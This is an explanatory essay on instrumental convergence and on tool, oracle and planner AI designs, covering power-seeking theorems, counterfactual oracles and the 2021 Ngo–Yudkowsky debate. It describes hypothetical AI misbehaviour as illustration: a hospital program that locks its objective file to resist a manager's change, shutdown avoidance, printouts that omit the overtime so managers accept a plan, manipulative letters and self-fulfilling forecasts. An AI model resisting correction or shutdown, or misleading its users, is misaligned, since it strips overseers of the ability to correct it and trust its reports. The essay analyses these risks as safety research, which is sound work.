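Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, argue that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to keep its goals. It requires an agent to take the means to the goals it has. An agent that drops a goal no longer has it, so it isn't failing to take the means to any goal it has. For example, a person who gives up the ambition to become a violinist and stops practising has not made a mistake in reasoning.

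The connected hospital program shows why this may not be much comfort. Suppose its programmers extend it to predict also what people will do to its own code. The manager intends to change the score from the waiting list to overtime. If the program lets her, it will follow plan C from then on and the list will reach 5,400. If it locks the file, the list will fall to 3,900. The program compares these futures by its current score, the waiting list, so it locks the file. A commenter on the paper's online summary described this kind of preference as E[Σ V_t0(s_t)], the expected sum of the values of all future states *s_t*, judged by *V_t0*, the values the agent has at the start. The commenter thought developers would likely build such systems, since humans are roughly like this and nobody has a good plan for building very useful AI that is not. If Southan and his co-authors are right about what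 rationality requires, as they may well be, then whether a machine resists changes to its goals depends on how its objective treats the future, which is a matter of design and training.

Sharadin (2024) found a gap at an earlier point in Bostrom's argument, which assumes that some things "promote" many goals. *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* considers two accounts of what that means. On a probabilistic account, something promotes a goal if it makes the goal more likely to come about. On a fit-based account, it has to suit the goal in some further way. Sharadin argued that neither account supports the dangerous form of convergence.

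### Counting reward functions

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) set out to replace these informal arguments with proofs in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, which they revised for publication in 2021. They use Markov decision processes, which have a finite set of states and a set of actions that lead from one state to the next, sometimes by chance. A reward function gives each state a number. An optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that collects as much reward as possible. Later rewards may count for less, with a reward *t* steps away multiplied by γ^t, where the discount rate γ lies between 0 and 1.

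A small example shows how the main results work. The hospital's agent can either accept being switched off, which leaves it in the state "off" for good, or stay on and settle permanently into one of three booking systems, X, Y or Z. It maximises only its long-run average reward, so only the final state matters. If the rewards for the four final states are drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, each state has a 1 in 4 chance of getting the highest reward. Staying on is best whenever that state is X, Y or Z, which happens with probability 3/4.

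Turner and colleagues proved a result that does not depend on drawing rewards at random. Any four different rewards, say 9, 6, 4 and 1, can be assigned to the four states in 24 ways. "Off" gets the 9 in six of them, so staying on is best in the other 18. The proof takes each assignment that makes "off" best and swaps the rewards of "off" and X, which makes staying on best. Different starting assignments give different results after the swap, so at least as many assignments favour staying on as favour switching off. In the theorems, "most reward functions" means that for any reward function, at least half of its rearrangements, leaving out ties, favour the choice with more options.

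Their measure of power, written POWER, is the average amount of reward that an agent could obtain from a state onwards, across many reward functions:

POWER(*s*) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of (best achievable value from *s* − reward at *s*)

The subtraction removes the reward for already being in *s*, which the agent cannot influence, and the fraction keeps the total finite as γ approaches 1. Suppose rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1. An agent that is off receives the same reward at every step, so its POWER is the average reward, 1/2. An agent that has stayed on can move to the best of X, Y and Z, and the best of three such rewards is 3/4 on average.

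The option with more POWER is usually the better choice, but not always. In one of the paper's examples, an agent can go to a junction that leads to three final states, or directly to a junction that leads to two of them. With evenly spread rewards, the three-state junction has a POWER of 3/4 and the two-state junction 2/3. Yet going to the three-state junction is the best first move for only a third of reward functions, because it is a detour whenever the agent is heading for a state that both junctions can reach.

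The paper's best-known application is to shutdown. An agent that has been switched off cannot reach any other state, while an agent that stays on usually can, so for most reward functions an optimal policy avoids being switched off. The same reasoning applies to the video game Pac-Man, where most reward functions, including ones unrelated to the game's score, favour escaping the nearest ghost. The theorems cover only optimal policies in finite environments whose state the agent can fully observe. They also require the larger set of options to contain a copy of the smaller one, a condition that irregular chance events can easily break.

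### Decision-makers that make mistakes

No real system is perfectly optimal, but Turner and Tadepalli (2022) showed in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* that the counting argument does not require optimality. They consider any procedure that takes an adjustable setting, such as a reward function, and returns a choice or a probability for each choice. The procedure is retargetable from a set of outcomes A to a set B if, whenever a setting makes A more likely to be chosen than B, rearranging that setting can make B more likely than A. If *n* different rearrangements do this, and they never lead to the same setting twice, then at least *n* times as many settings favour B as favour A.

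In the hospital case, A is "off" and B is the set of X, Y and Z. Swapping the reward of "off" with that of X, Y or Z gives three rearrangements, so *n* is 3, and the theorem gives the ratio of 18 to 6. Now suppose the agent makes mistakes, picking the state with the highest reward 70% of the time and each of the other three 10% of the time. It then switches off 70% of the time when "off" has the highest reward, and stays on 90% of the time when X does. The ratio is still 18 to 6, because the proof requires only that the swap reverse which choice is more likely. Even an agent that ignores rewards and picks one of the four final states at random will stay on three quarters of the time. An agent that accepts being switched off whatever its setting is not retargetable, so the theorem does not apply to it.

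For trained systems, the procedure is the whole training process, its setting is the reward function that developers choose, and its result is a trained policy. Turner and Tadepalli illustrated this with the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which a player explores rooms full of traps and collects treasure. No choice of reward could make DQN, an early deep-learning method, learn to leave the first room, so it was not retargetable towards the rest of the game. Go-Explore, a later method, explores far more of the game, and rewards for distant treasures can redirect it. Turner and Tadepalli inferred that better training methods are usually more retargetable, which would strengthen the tendency as AI improves. They described extending this to powerful real-world agents as speculation. One reason for caution is that a network trained on a reward may not adopt that reward as its goal, as in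 the maze example of Hubinger and colleagues.

The kind of reward the procedure can be given also matters. At the start of *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player has five possible actions. If four of them lead to death and only climbing down the ladder is safe, an agent rewarded for single actions will choose a deadly one under most rewards, because there are more of them. An agent rewarded for what happens later will climb down under most rewards, because a living player can still reach far more outcomes. Turner and Tadepalli considered the agent rewarded only for single actions less worrying, but also less useful.

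### Designers do not pick goals at random

The theorems count rearrangements of a reward function, giving each equal weight. Turner and colleagues acknowledged that some rearrangements may be much more likely than others in practice, since AI designers usually try to specify a good reward. Thorstad calls this problem designer neutrality. Suppose developers try to train an agent that accepts being switched off, and succeed 95% of the time. The highest reward then falls on "off" in 95% of cases, even though only six of the 24 rearrangements put it there.

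Thorstad gives a human example, in which he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. With blackmail and murder added to his options, most rearrangements of his values would favour a crime. But people don't acquire their values by anything like shuffling, so this doesn't show that he narrowly escaped becoming a criminal. He thinks a superintelligent system with reasonable, though imperfect, training would also be unlikely to end up with shuffled values.

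He accepts that training can give a system the wrong goal. In one experiment he cites, an agent learned to open chests with keys, but in surroundings with many keys it kept collecting keys and ignored the chests. He argues that such cases come from very simple systems, and that none comes close to a goal for which an agent would sacrifice humanity. The examples don't settle whether training could produce such a goal. Turner and colleagues had already noted briefly that it may be hard to specify rewards that do not favour harmful power-seeking. Even a natural choice of reward, such as one for shorter waiting lists, can favour avoiding shutdown, because an agent that has been switched off cannot earn much of it.

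Thorstad's other main objection is that the counts depend on how one divides up the outcomes. In his example, "off" is replaced with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states where the agent can do things like count sheep but can never leave. If Dreamland has nine states and there are still three booking systems, the highest of twelve random rewards falls in Dreamland three quarters of the time. By the reasoning of the theorems, most reward functions would now send the agent to Dreamland permanently. Either this would work, and developers have an easy way to make agents harmless, or it wouldn't, because a sensible agent would value all nine states much as it values being off, and counting states is a poor way to predict what agents do.

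The second possibility seems much more likely for the hospital agent. It is scored on the waiting list, and nine ways of counting sheep all result in the same list. This makes the theorems less reliable as forecasts, but it does not make shutdown score any better for this agent. Whether the agent would avoid shutdown depends on what its objective is, and the theorems were meant to make knowing that unnecessary.

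### Keeping options open and taking power

In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), Gallow assumed random goals for the sake of argument and used decision theory to work out what would follow. He found that agents with randomly selected desires would still tend to leave less to chance and to preserve their own desires. As Thorstad reports, they would also tend to preserve their options. This list is much shorter than Bostrom's. Gallow also argued that disempowering humans might not even preserve options, since it would leave an agent with fewer others to interact with.

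Thorstad divides the argument from Bostrom's thesis to catastrophe into separate claims: that power would help agents achieve many goals, that many agents would pursue it, and that they would pursue it so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. Money, for example, would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. He argues that the theorems support claims near the beginning of this argument. An agent with high POWER is well placed to achieve whatever goals it has, which might include saving the whales.

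Turner and colleagues conjectured, but did not prove, that optimal agents tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. They wrote that they did not yet formally understand when seeking POWER would disempower other agents. In the small hospital case, the agent takes power from no one by choosing between X, Y and Z. It does take power from the manager if it stays on after she has decided to switch it off. Her loss is tiny compared with the disempowerment of humanity, but she would need to be able to switch the agent off to correct its other mistakes.

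## Early proposals for AI that only answers questions, 2012 to 2019

A manager can ignore the plans a program prints, so she does not need to switch off a program that does nothing else. Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed building advanced AI on this principle in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012). Over the next seven years, researchers argued about whether such a system would be safe and whether people would keep using it once they could use an agent instead.

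### Karnofsky's tool

Karnofsky was explaining why GiveWell did not recommend donations to the Singularity Institute, which later became MIRI. He complained that its researchers simply assumed any advanced AI would be an agent. His counterexample was Google Maps, which considers several routes, scores each on factors such as distance and likely traffic, and displays the best. A user who dislikes the route can change the settings and look at another. Karnofsky called such software a tool, and described how it differs from an agent with two short sets of instructions:

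- Tool: calculate which action scores highest on the existing data, then show the user that action, its likely effects and the alternatives.
- Agent: calculate which action scores highest on the existing data, then carry it out.

A year earlier, *Phone conversation, 5/10/11* (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011) discussed a version written as a short program, which amounts to the hospital planner's formula with a report at the end.

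Karnofsky saw no reason to expect a tool to deceive its user, because its instructions do not tell it to achieve anything through what it displays. It might still misunderstand a question and rank the wrong option first. He thought agents were far more dangerous. He put the chance of disaster from a superintelligent agent above 90%, even if 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked its goals, because complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them along the way. A tool would let people test a set of goals safely before giving those goals to an agent.

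Karnofsky also answered three objections. Some people expected advanced AI to come from programs that rewrite themselves, and thought such programs would have to be agents. He replied that the rewriting could stop after a fixed number of rounds and produce a new tool. Others worried that a tool would take dangerous actions to collect data. He answered that it could treat its data as fixed and recommend collecting more, with reasons. The third objection was that people racing for power would build agents anyway. He thought the remedy then was to stop them, since people in such a hurry would be unlikely to use any theory of safe goals.

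Karnofsky expected tools to be the normal form of advanced AI, since almost all software could already run that way. He also suspected, without much confidence, that intelligence always involves considering and scoring possible actions before taking any. If so, a programmer could always leave out the step of taking action.

### Yudkowsky's reply

In June 2012, Yudkowsky replied, accepting that a tool might turn out to be the best design but arguing that research on safe goals would still be necessary. The program that Karnofsky had sketched with Tallinn had four parts that nobody knew how to build: a way to work out what the user wants, a world model, a search that finds good actions without trying them all, and a way to explain the result. An agent needs most of the same parts, and engineers could get them wrong in either system.

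The search is also less simple than it sounds. Yudkowsky's example was Rubik's Cube, where it took 15 years to prove that some positions need at least 20 moves, and another 15 to produce a program that could solve any position in 20 or fewer. People did this by studying the puzzle's structure and inventing new algorithms, so a planner that outdid them at such problems would have to do original research and write its own code.

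Users may also be unable to check a planner's answer, such as a claim that a certain DNA sequence makes a protein that cures cancer. They might then change the score to reward plans that people understand, which would make users' beliefs part of the objective. In an example Yudkowsky borrowed from a commenter, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and the system answers that he will certainly die soon. The patient then kills himself, which gets rid of the disease at no cost and makes the prediction correct. Scoring answers only by how good the result is for the patient would avoid this answer, but it would also reward false statements that lead him to a good result.

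*Superintelligence 16*, a set of notes for an online reading group, suggests that a tool could avoid this problem by searching for a good plan instead of for a message that gets results. Suppose the hospital's list will stay at 5,000 if the managers reject the printed plan. They have a 20% chance of accepting plan A, which would cut the list by 1,100 patients, and a 90% chance of accepting plan B, which would cut it by 700. They are more likely to accept plan A if the printout leaves out the overtime.

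| Printout | Reduction if accepted | Chance of acceptance | Average reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A, described in full | 1,100 | 20% | 220 |
| Plan B, described in full | 700 | 90% | 630 |
| Plan A, without the overtime figure | 1,100 | 80% | 880 |

A program that searches for plans chooses plan A, and nothing in its score favours hiding the overtime, because the score ignores the chance of acceptance. A program that searches for messages chooses the misleading printout. Both follow the instruction "make suggestions, don't act", so Yudkowsky considered an English description of a tool poor evidence of safety.

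Yudkowsky also disputed that most software works like Google Maps. A computer moves data around its memory without the user's approval, a car adjusts its fuel mixture by itself, and trading programs place orders within microseconds. People notice the programs that wait for their input, but these are a small part of all software. He admitted that he had made little progress on stating precisely how much safety comes from having a person approve each suggestion.

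In the discussion, Karnofsky asked whether developers could turn AIXI, the mathematical agent in Armstrong's example, into a tool. Yudkowsky replied that AIXI predicts only its own sensory data, using a vast mixture of programs whose internal descriptions of the world nobody could recognise. Karnofsky thought that developers could build an interface to make the predictions understandable, as they had for other software. As a counterexample, Yudkowsky cited the winning entry in the Netflix Prize, a competition to predict film ratings, which blended 107 algorithms. Deep learning has since strengthened Yudkowsky's case, because a trained network does not show a list of candidates and scores.

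### Oracles, genies, sovereigns and tools

In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom compared tools with three other kinds of system. He defined each by what it does, and all four could exist at the hospital:

| Type | What it does | Example at the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | Answers questions | Predicts the waiting list if the theatres open on Saturdays |
| Genie | Carries out a command, then waits for the next | Books a month of Saturday operations on request |
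| Sovereign | Pursues broad, long-term objectives without waiting for commands | Runs the hospital for years |
| Tool | Processes information without being designed to pursue goals | Calculates a rota as a spreadsheet adds up a column |

*Superintelligence 15*, from the same reading group, arranges these types by how strongly the system acts on preferences and how much say people keep in what it does.

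Bostrom thought the types could ultimately achieve much the same things, because each could imitate the others. An oracle can give step-by-step instructions, or even write the code for a genie, and a genie that receives only questions behaves like an oracle. The types differ mainly in the precautions people can take. With an oracle, someone can read the answer before anything happens. A genie could show a preview of its plan, but *Superintelligence 15* points out that the preview has to leave out most of the future, so it helps only if the system knows which details might bother its user.

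An oracle needs a carefully chosen goal. If it tries to maximise its accuracy over all the questions it will receive, it has an incentive to steer people towards easy ones. Bostrom suggested giving it the goal of answering a single question and then stopping. For the next question, its operators would restart the same program from the beginning. They could also ask several differently built oracles and read the answers only if they all matched. Some answers, such as mathematical proofs, are easy to check even if the oracle is untrustworthy. Checking a random sample of the others would help less, because a deceptive oracle could lie whenever it expected that people couldn't verify the answer.

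Bostrom described two ways that a powerful search by a tool AI could cause harm. In one of them, the search might find a solution that satisfies the score in a way nobody intended, and the harm occurs when people follow the plan. His example was an evolutionary search that had to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal, without a component normally considered essential. The circuit it found worked as a radio receiver and amplified signals from nearby computers, so the same design might do nothing if built elsewhere.

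The program might also plan how to carry out its own search. With 10^18 hospital plans to consider, it would benefit from more computers and from people not interrupting it. If it could act on a plan to get these, it would already be behaving like an agent. The hospital planner cannot do this because it has no way to start jobs on other machines.

Bostrom therefore suggested that it might be better to build an agent deliberately, with its values in a known place where programmers could inspect them, than to let one emerge by accident. Most trained networks do not store their values in a known place. He did not rank the four types by safety. An oracle is easier to control than a sovereign, but it could give its operator enormous power, whereas a sovereign might resist an operator who tried to abuse its power.

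### Answers that change what they describe

An answer can affect the world even if it contains no plan. A commenter on *Superintelligence 16* imagined a map service that prevents traffic jams by giving drivers different routes. Its prediction of the traffic on a street depends on how many drivers it has sent there. In the short story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019), Demski explores whether a machine trained only to make accurate predictions might learn to make self-fulfilling ones.

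Suppose the hospital can publish a forecast of how many nurses will resign this year. If it publishes nothing, 15 will resign on average. If it publishes a forecast below 30, the staff are reassured, and either 6 or 14 resign, with equal probability. If it publishes a forecast of 30 or more, the staff become convinced that the wards will be unbearable, and exactly 60 resign.

| Published forecast | Nurses who resign | Average squared error |
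|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 or 14 | 16 |
| 15 | 6 or 14 | 41 |
| 60 | 60 | 0 |

The forecasts of 10 and 60 are both self-fulfilling, since each equals the average number of resignations that follows it. The forecast of 15, which describes what would have happened without any announcement, has a larger error than either. A system that chose its forecast to minimise error, and accounted for how the nurses would react, would publish 60 because a mass resignation is easier to predict. It would do so even if harming the hospital were not part of its objective.

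Perdomo and colleagues (2020) developed the mathematics of this situation in *Performative Prediction*. They write θ for a predictor's settings and D(θ) for the distribution of outcomes when people use that predictor. Its performative risk is

PR(θ) = average loss of θ on outcomes drawn from D(θ)

A predictor is performatively optimal if no other predictor has a lower performative risk. It is performatively stable if it has the lowest average loss on the outcomes it causes, so retraining on those outcomes would leave it unchanged. In the hospital case, 10 and 60 are both stable, but only 60 is optimal. "Optimal" refers only to the accuracy of the forecast, not to whether the outcome is good for the hospital.

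How developers train the system therefore matters. Ordinary retraining fits each new forecast to the outcomes that followed the last one. If the hospital starts with a forecast of 15, an average of 10 nurses leave, and the next forecast is 10 and stays there. If it starts with 35, the forecast ends up at 60. The result depends on the starting forecast because retraining doesn't compare the two futures. A system that chooses its forecast by predicting the effects of publishing it reaches 60 from either start.

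Perdomo and colleagues also found conditions under which retraining always settles on one stable predictor. If a change of one unit in θ moves the distribution of outcomes by at most ε, then for suitably smooth and strongly curved losses it is enough that

ε < γ/β

where γ is the minimum curvature of the loss and β limits how quickly its slope can change. For the squared error of a single forecast, γ and β are equal, so ε has to be below 1. Suppose that resignations instead average 8 + 0.2 × forecast, which makes ε 0.2. A forecast of 15 leads to 11 resignations, a forecast of 11 to 10.2, and repeated retraining approaches 10. The earlier example breaks the condition because a tiny change in the forecast, from just below 30 to 30, adds 50 resignations.

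### Scoring only the answers that nobody reads

In *Good and Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (2017), Armstrong and O'Rorke proposed the counterfactual oracle, a design meant to remove the incentive to influence readers. After the oracle produces an answer, a random device determines whether to withhold it before anyone sees it. If the answer is withheld, an automatic system later scores it against what happened. If people read the answer, the oracle receives a score of zero, however accurate the answer was.

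With a 1% chance of withholding the answer, the oracle's average score is

0.01 × (average accuracy score when nobody reads the answer) + 0.99 × 0

This formula doesn't include an answer's effect on its readers, so the oracle gains nothing by frightening or reassuring them. The best forecast for the nurses is now 15, which correctly predicts how many would leave if nobody read it. In the 99% of cases where the hospital publishes the forecast, only 10 nurses leave on average, so it appears to have been wrong.

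The design produces little training data. Only about 10 in every 1,000 questions produce a score that the oracle can learn from, so collecting 1,000 scores takes about 100,000 questions. A hospital that asks one question a week would wait almost two years on average for a scored answer, and would have a 59% chance of getting none in the first year. Withholding 10% of the answers would produce scores ten times as fast, but the managers would go without a forecast one week in ten. Developers could reduce the number of questions needed by first training the oracle on records from before it existed, since nobody could have read its answers then.

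The method also requires that the oracle cannot influence the random device and that the staff cannot learn the withheld answer another way, such as from a second forecasting system that prints the same number. It assumes that training produces a system whose choices depend only on this score. Training with the right reward does not guarantee this, as with the network that learned to find red objects instead of doors. Later designs such as Scientist AI are also meant to produce predictions that are not chosen for their effects.

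A counterfactual oracle is much less useful as a planner. If nobody reads a plan, nobody carries it out, so the plan has no result to score. When the device withholds a plan for the waiting list, the list will be about 5,000 after six months whether the page contained plan A, plan C or nonsense. All plans get the same score, so the oracle cannot learn which is better. Scoring plans that people read would supply the missing information, but it would also bring back the incentive to write persuasive ones.

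One partial solution is for the managers to ask the oracle which plan a committee would choose after a month of study. When the device withholds the answer, a committee studies the question for a month, and its choice becomes the correct answer. The rest of the time, the hospital gets the committee's likely plan immediately. The oracle can learn this task, but it has no incentive to find a plan that the committee would have missed.

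Armstrong and O'Rorke's other design, the low-bandwidth oracle, limits how much information an answer can contain. People write a short list of acceptable answers in advance, and the oracle can only choose from it. They can then score the oracle on the real result. The hospital's list of 1,024 plans would suit this design, since a choice among them conveys only 10 bits. But the managers must first check that none of the plans is dangerous, and the oracle can never suggest a plan they have not considered.

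### Whether tools could compete with agents

These designs make a system safer by slowing it down or restricting its answers, which may discourage people from using them. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), the pseudonymous essayist Gwern argued that agents would outcompete tools for two reasons. Agents would be worth more to their owners because they do not have to wait for people. They would also become more intelligent, because a system that can learn to choose actions can learn to choose which data to study, how long to think about a problem and when to consult a database.

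Delay can matter more than the difference between a good plan and a mediocre one. Suppose the hospital loses 20 operations a week because patients cancel and no manager approves replacements in time. An agent that fills those places at once would allow 520 more operations in six months, while choosing plan A over plan B shortens the list by only 400. *Superintelligence 15* makes the related point that a daily check takes little time, but requiring a person to understand every internal decision could make a system too slow to compete.

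Planning can also create pressure to use agents instead of tools. According to *Tools versus agents*, agents are much more useful for complex plans that involve research and experiments, because each result affects what to do next. The paper also notes that a tool's plans may favour particular future uses of the tool, even if the tool has no preferences. For example, the plan that shortens the waiting list most might begin by connecting the program to the booking system. A manager who follows that plan turns the tool into an agent, though nobody designed any part of the program to make this happen.

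If Gwern's argument was right, companies would connect successful question-answering systems to other software and let them act, agents would win business from tools that did the same work, and even the best answering systems would learn to take actions such as searching for information. The argument would look wrong if the strongest systems continued to give advice from fixed data while people carried out each step. Companies began to test this in 2022 by giving language models software to operate.

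In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), K. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, argued that AI would probably develop as a growing collection of services, each with a limited task. A translation service, for example, could become better than any human translator without having plans for the world. Other services could design, train and test new ones, so the collection could acquire any ability that people wanted. He called this model comprehensive AI services.

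Drexler argued that people could automate almost everything, including AI research, without building a single agent that pursues its own long-term goals, though he did not claim that nobody would build one. If a task requires action, a service can act within a fixed time and budget and then stop. A hospital, for example, could use one service to predict cancellations, another to propose a rota and a third to send the appointment letters. He expected developers to keep the research that improves a service separate from the service itself, so a translation system would not need to redesign itself to improve.

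He predicted that the most capable AI would remain a set of bounded services, and that AI research would be automated task by task under human direction. A single system that did most kinds of work and pursued its own objectives over long periods would count against this, especially if it outperformed the separate services. The spread of agents, which Gwern expected, would not be enough to refute him, because an agent can also be a bounded service. A program that books operations for a week and then stops is one example. Deciding between the two forecasts requires evidence about how long systems act without approval, how many kinds of task each one handles, and whether its objectives last beyond the assigned task.

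## The 2021 debate over a planner that considers only hypothetical situations

On 5 and 8 September 2021, Ngo and Yudkowsky argued in a chat room about a planner that writes plans but never acts on them, which people might build because it seemed safe. Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, moderated. Ngo thought AI could come to understand the world much better than people do and still have little tendency to pursue goals in it. Yudkowsky thought such an AI was possible, but that existing methods were unlikely to produce one.

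Yudkowsky had a very demanding task in mind. He expected that only a few groups would have artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can learn and reason across as many subjects as people can, for the first three months to two years after it became possible to build. In that time, one of them would have to use it to stop everyone else from building a version that destroyed the world. He called this a pivotal act. His stand-in example was building molecule-sized machines to melt every GPU, the type of chip that runs most AI. Nobody knows how to do anything like this, so a planner that found a way would have to be far better than people at planning. Ngo was thinking of systems only somewhat beyond human ability, which might help with research on alignment, the problem of giving AI the goals its developers intend.

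Yudkowsky later asked readers not to present any point from the conversation as his main argument, because he had chosen his replies to suit Ngo's questions.

### Red cars and blue cars

On the first day, Ngo distinguished solving intellectual problems from achieving outcomes in the world, and suggested that AI that only solved intellectual problems would be less dangerous. Yudkowsky replied that every output of an AI has effects in the world, whatever the programmers call the task. He described the dangerous kind of work as a search for inputs that lead, through some process, to a result with a high score. The hospital planner's formula describes a search of this kind, for a plan whose predicted outcome scores well.

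Yudkowsky illustrated the point with cars. Engineers who train a system to drive red cars will find that it can also drive blue ones, because driving hardly depends on a car's colour. They might make it refuse to drive blue cars, but it would still be able to. He thought the same was true of abilities that look much less alike. Humans evolved to chip stone axes and outwit one another, yet they can also prove theorems, so he expected that whatever makes a system good at theorems would also help it to manipulate people.

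Whether proving theorems and manipulating people require the same skills is an empirical question. The comparison with driving red and blue cars offers no evidence about it, since nobody disputes that those require the same skills. Ngo pointed out that people who don't know how human abilities work will tend to lump them together. Yudkowsky agreed, saying that someone who knew nothing about eyes, ears or the brain areas that serve them would expect anything that can see to be able to hear. But he still thought Ngo was making the opposite mistake of imagining abilities as more separate than they are.

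Ngo cited as evidence GPT-3, a 2020 language model that could do some reasoning but showed little agency. He added that humans evolved under pressure to survive and compete, whereas a network trained on mathematics would face no such pressure. Yudkowsky accepted the difference, but he thought GPT-3 worked by combining a huge number of shallow, memorised patterns, and he doubted that this would be enough for a pivotal act.

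Ngo and Yudkowsky came closest to agreement on theorem-proving. Ngo imagined training one system to set problems and another to solve them, and expected that the solver could become far better than any human without acquiring goals about the real world. Yudkowsky allowed that a system might prove a theorem slightly beyond human reach, such as the ABC conjecture in number theory, by combining a very deep search with shallow patterns learned by practising against itself. He said that if a machine-readable proof of some theorem could save the world, he would immediately make theorem-proving his line of research. But he knew of no such theorem, and he didn't think that proving one had much in common with alignment research.

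Together they identified three ways science differs from theorem-proving. A computer can check a formal proof, but people have to understand and judge a scientific result. Scientific hypotheses are about the real world, so a system that makes them has to model it. Designing an experiment is also a form of planning, because the scientist looks for a set-up whose results will distinguish between the hypotheses. For example, a hospital program that studies last year's records has to model the hospital. If it also decides which ward should try a new rota so that it can learn from the result, it is choosing an action for its effects.

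Yudkowsky conceded that a system that only analysed data it had no part in collecting might be less dangerous than an active scientist. Ngo suggested that the ability to affect the world is a matter of degree, and that a scientist needs much less of it than a chief executive. Yudkowsky replied that the amount matters less than what a system needs to affect the world at all. For someone in the sixteenth century, making one mRNA vaccine would be about as hard as making a million.

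Ngo also described an AI scientist trained on experiments lasting hours or days, which might be brilliant over that period but forget what it was doing if it ran for a month. Yudkowsky answered with Transformer-XL, a language model that, as he remembered it, had trained on stretches of about 380 tokens and then coped with about 4,000, roughly a tenfold increase. He said a hundredfold increase would not surprise him. Ngo said it would surprise him a little, though he assumed it would happen eventually. Experiments could settle this disagreement, unlike most of what they discussed.

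### By what criterion the planner chooses

On 8 September, Ngo began with the visual cortex, which processes what the eyes see. It recognises objects impressively well without searching for high-scoring results. Yudkowsky agreed, but noted that no animal consists entirely of visual cortex. A whole cat finds movements that catch mice, even though much of its brain may never run a search. Each failed hunt slightly adjusts parts of its brain, and over time these adjustments shape its habits towards catching mice.

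Ngo then imagined a system that makes much better plans than any human and is purely "epistemic", meaning concerned with knowledge and not with action. When Yudkowsky asked what would make a planner epistemic, Ngo said it would only write its plans down for people to look at.

Yudkowsky asked what criterion the system would use to select those plans. He argued that if the system designs a molecular machine, it makes no obvious difference whether the system sends the DNA sequence straight to a laboratory or a person reads the sequence and retypes it into an email. Ngo replied that the visual cortex can recognise objects without choosing them for their consequences, and asked why a planner couldn't produce plans in the same way.

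Ngo guessed Yudkowsky would reply that a planner trained on feedback about its plans might learn to write plans that get good feedback instead of plans that are good. Yudkowsky agreed that this was one problem, and said that a planner selected for making people press "approve" is still finding ways to bring about an outcome. But he asked Ngo to suppose that the developers avoided this problem and got exactly the planner they wanted. Its plans would still be ones that lead to high-scoring outcomes when people follow them. He said that the work is consequentialist whatever does it, even a mindless outcome pump, and that asking for planning without this property is like asking for water that isn't wet.

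This seems right as a claim about what planning is. The hospital program selects plans by their predicted consequences even if nobody carries them out, and a planner that ignored consequences would be no help with the waiting list. But the claim doesn't specify which outcomes score highly. It also doesn't imply that the planner chooses its words for their effect on the reader, as a program searching for persuasive printouts would. The meaning of "planning" doesn't determine whether training would produce such a program.

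### A planner for situations it is not in

Ngo next proposed the hypothetical planner. Its developers would give it a situation that they are not in, and it would produce a plan that would achieve the goal if someone in that situation followed it. Ngo thought this was different from a system that tries to achieve goals in its own situation.

Yudkowsky accepted that this was a coherent thing to build. He said it might be noticeably less dangerous, partly because it would not be optimising the real world, though still dangerous. He then gave three reasons not to expect too much from it.

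He replied first that training might not produce such a planner. Natural selection favoured people who left many descendants, yet few people make that their explicit aim. Similarly, developers could train a system entirely on invented situations and get one that cared about more than those situations. The analogy with evolution supports this prediction only to the extent that gradient descent works like natural selection. The formula for the hospital planner doesn't have this problem, because a programmer wrote it.

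His second reason was that a plan could harm the people who read it. If the planner's output would kill its operators or corrupt their minds in the imagined situation, it might do the same in reality. For example, a manager might enter an invented hospital whose nurses refuse to work on Saturdays, and the best plan might include a letter so persuasive that almost anyone who reads it will do what it asks. The manager would read the letter when she checked the printout, so it could persuade her too. This danger depends on how capable the planner is. A program that chooses among ten yes-or-no decisions can't write such a letter, but one that could design molecular machines might be able to.

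The third point was that anyone can give the planner the real situation. Yudkowsky suggested imagining the safe-seeming planner, feeding it actual problems without changing anything else inside it, and noticing that it is now very dangerous. He concluded that the danger had always come from the structure of planning itself, not from the system caring about reality.

A planner that accepts any situation as input also accepts the real one. People would have a strong reason to enter the real situation, since a plan for an invented hospital helps a real one only if the two are alike. How dangerous that would be is a separate question. The planner would still only print a plan, and the printout would do harm only if the plan is harmful and somebody follows it, or if reading it does harm.

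### The one line of code

Soares interrupted here to raise an objection he expected from some future readers, that a hypothetical planner given a real problem still only describes plans that would work, while a dangerous agent executes them. Yudkowsky agreed that this was a difference, but replied that the planner is "only one line of outer shell command away" from being the dangerous thing. A shell is a program in which users type commands to run other programs, so a single command could pass the planner's output to software that carries it out.

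Two days later, Ngo wrote a summary of the debate in which the one line of code was a different one. In his version, the planner becomes the dangerous system when someone gives it the current situation as its input. The hospital program shows why these are separate changes:

| Situation given to the planner | A person reads the plan | Software carries out the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Invented hospital | Training exercise for managers | Simulation |
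| Real hospital | Advice | Agent |

A planner for invented situations needs two changes before it can act on the real hospital. Ngo's line of code turns the training exercise into advice, and Yudkowsky's makes the system act on that advice.

Both changes may be easy to make. The second sometimes takes more than one line of code, because an agent also needs to know how to perform each step. If the plan is a DNA sequence, one command could order it from a laboratory. For other plans, an engineer could have the planner replan after every step. Soares observed that this is easier than writing a complete plan in advance, since the system only has to deal with problems as they begin to arise.

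The one-line claim is therefore persuasive that little separates a strong planner from an agent, so developers can't rely on the planner staying a planner once other people have access to it. But it doesn't show that a planner is dangerous if nobody makes the change. In the comments below Ngo and Yudkowsky's transcript, one reader readily accepted that somebody foolish would run a capable planner unsafely, but could not see why careful people couldn't run it safely by asking only for plans that would succeed if executed.

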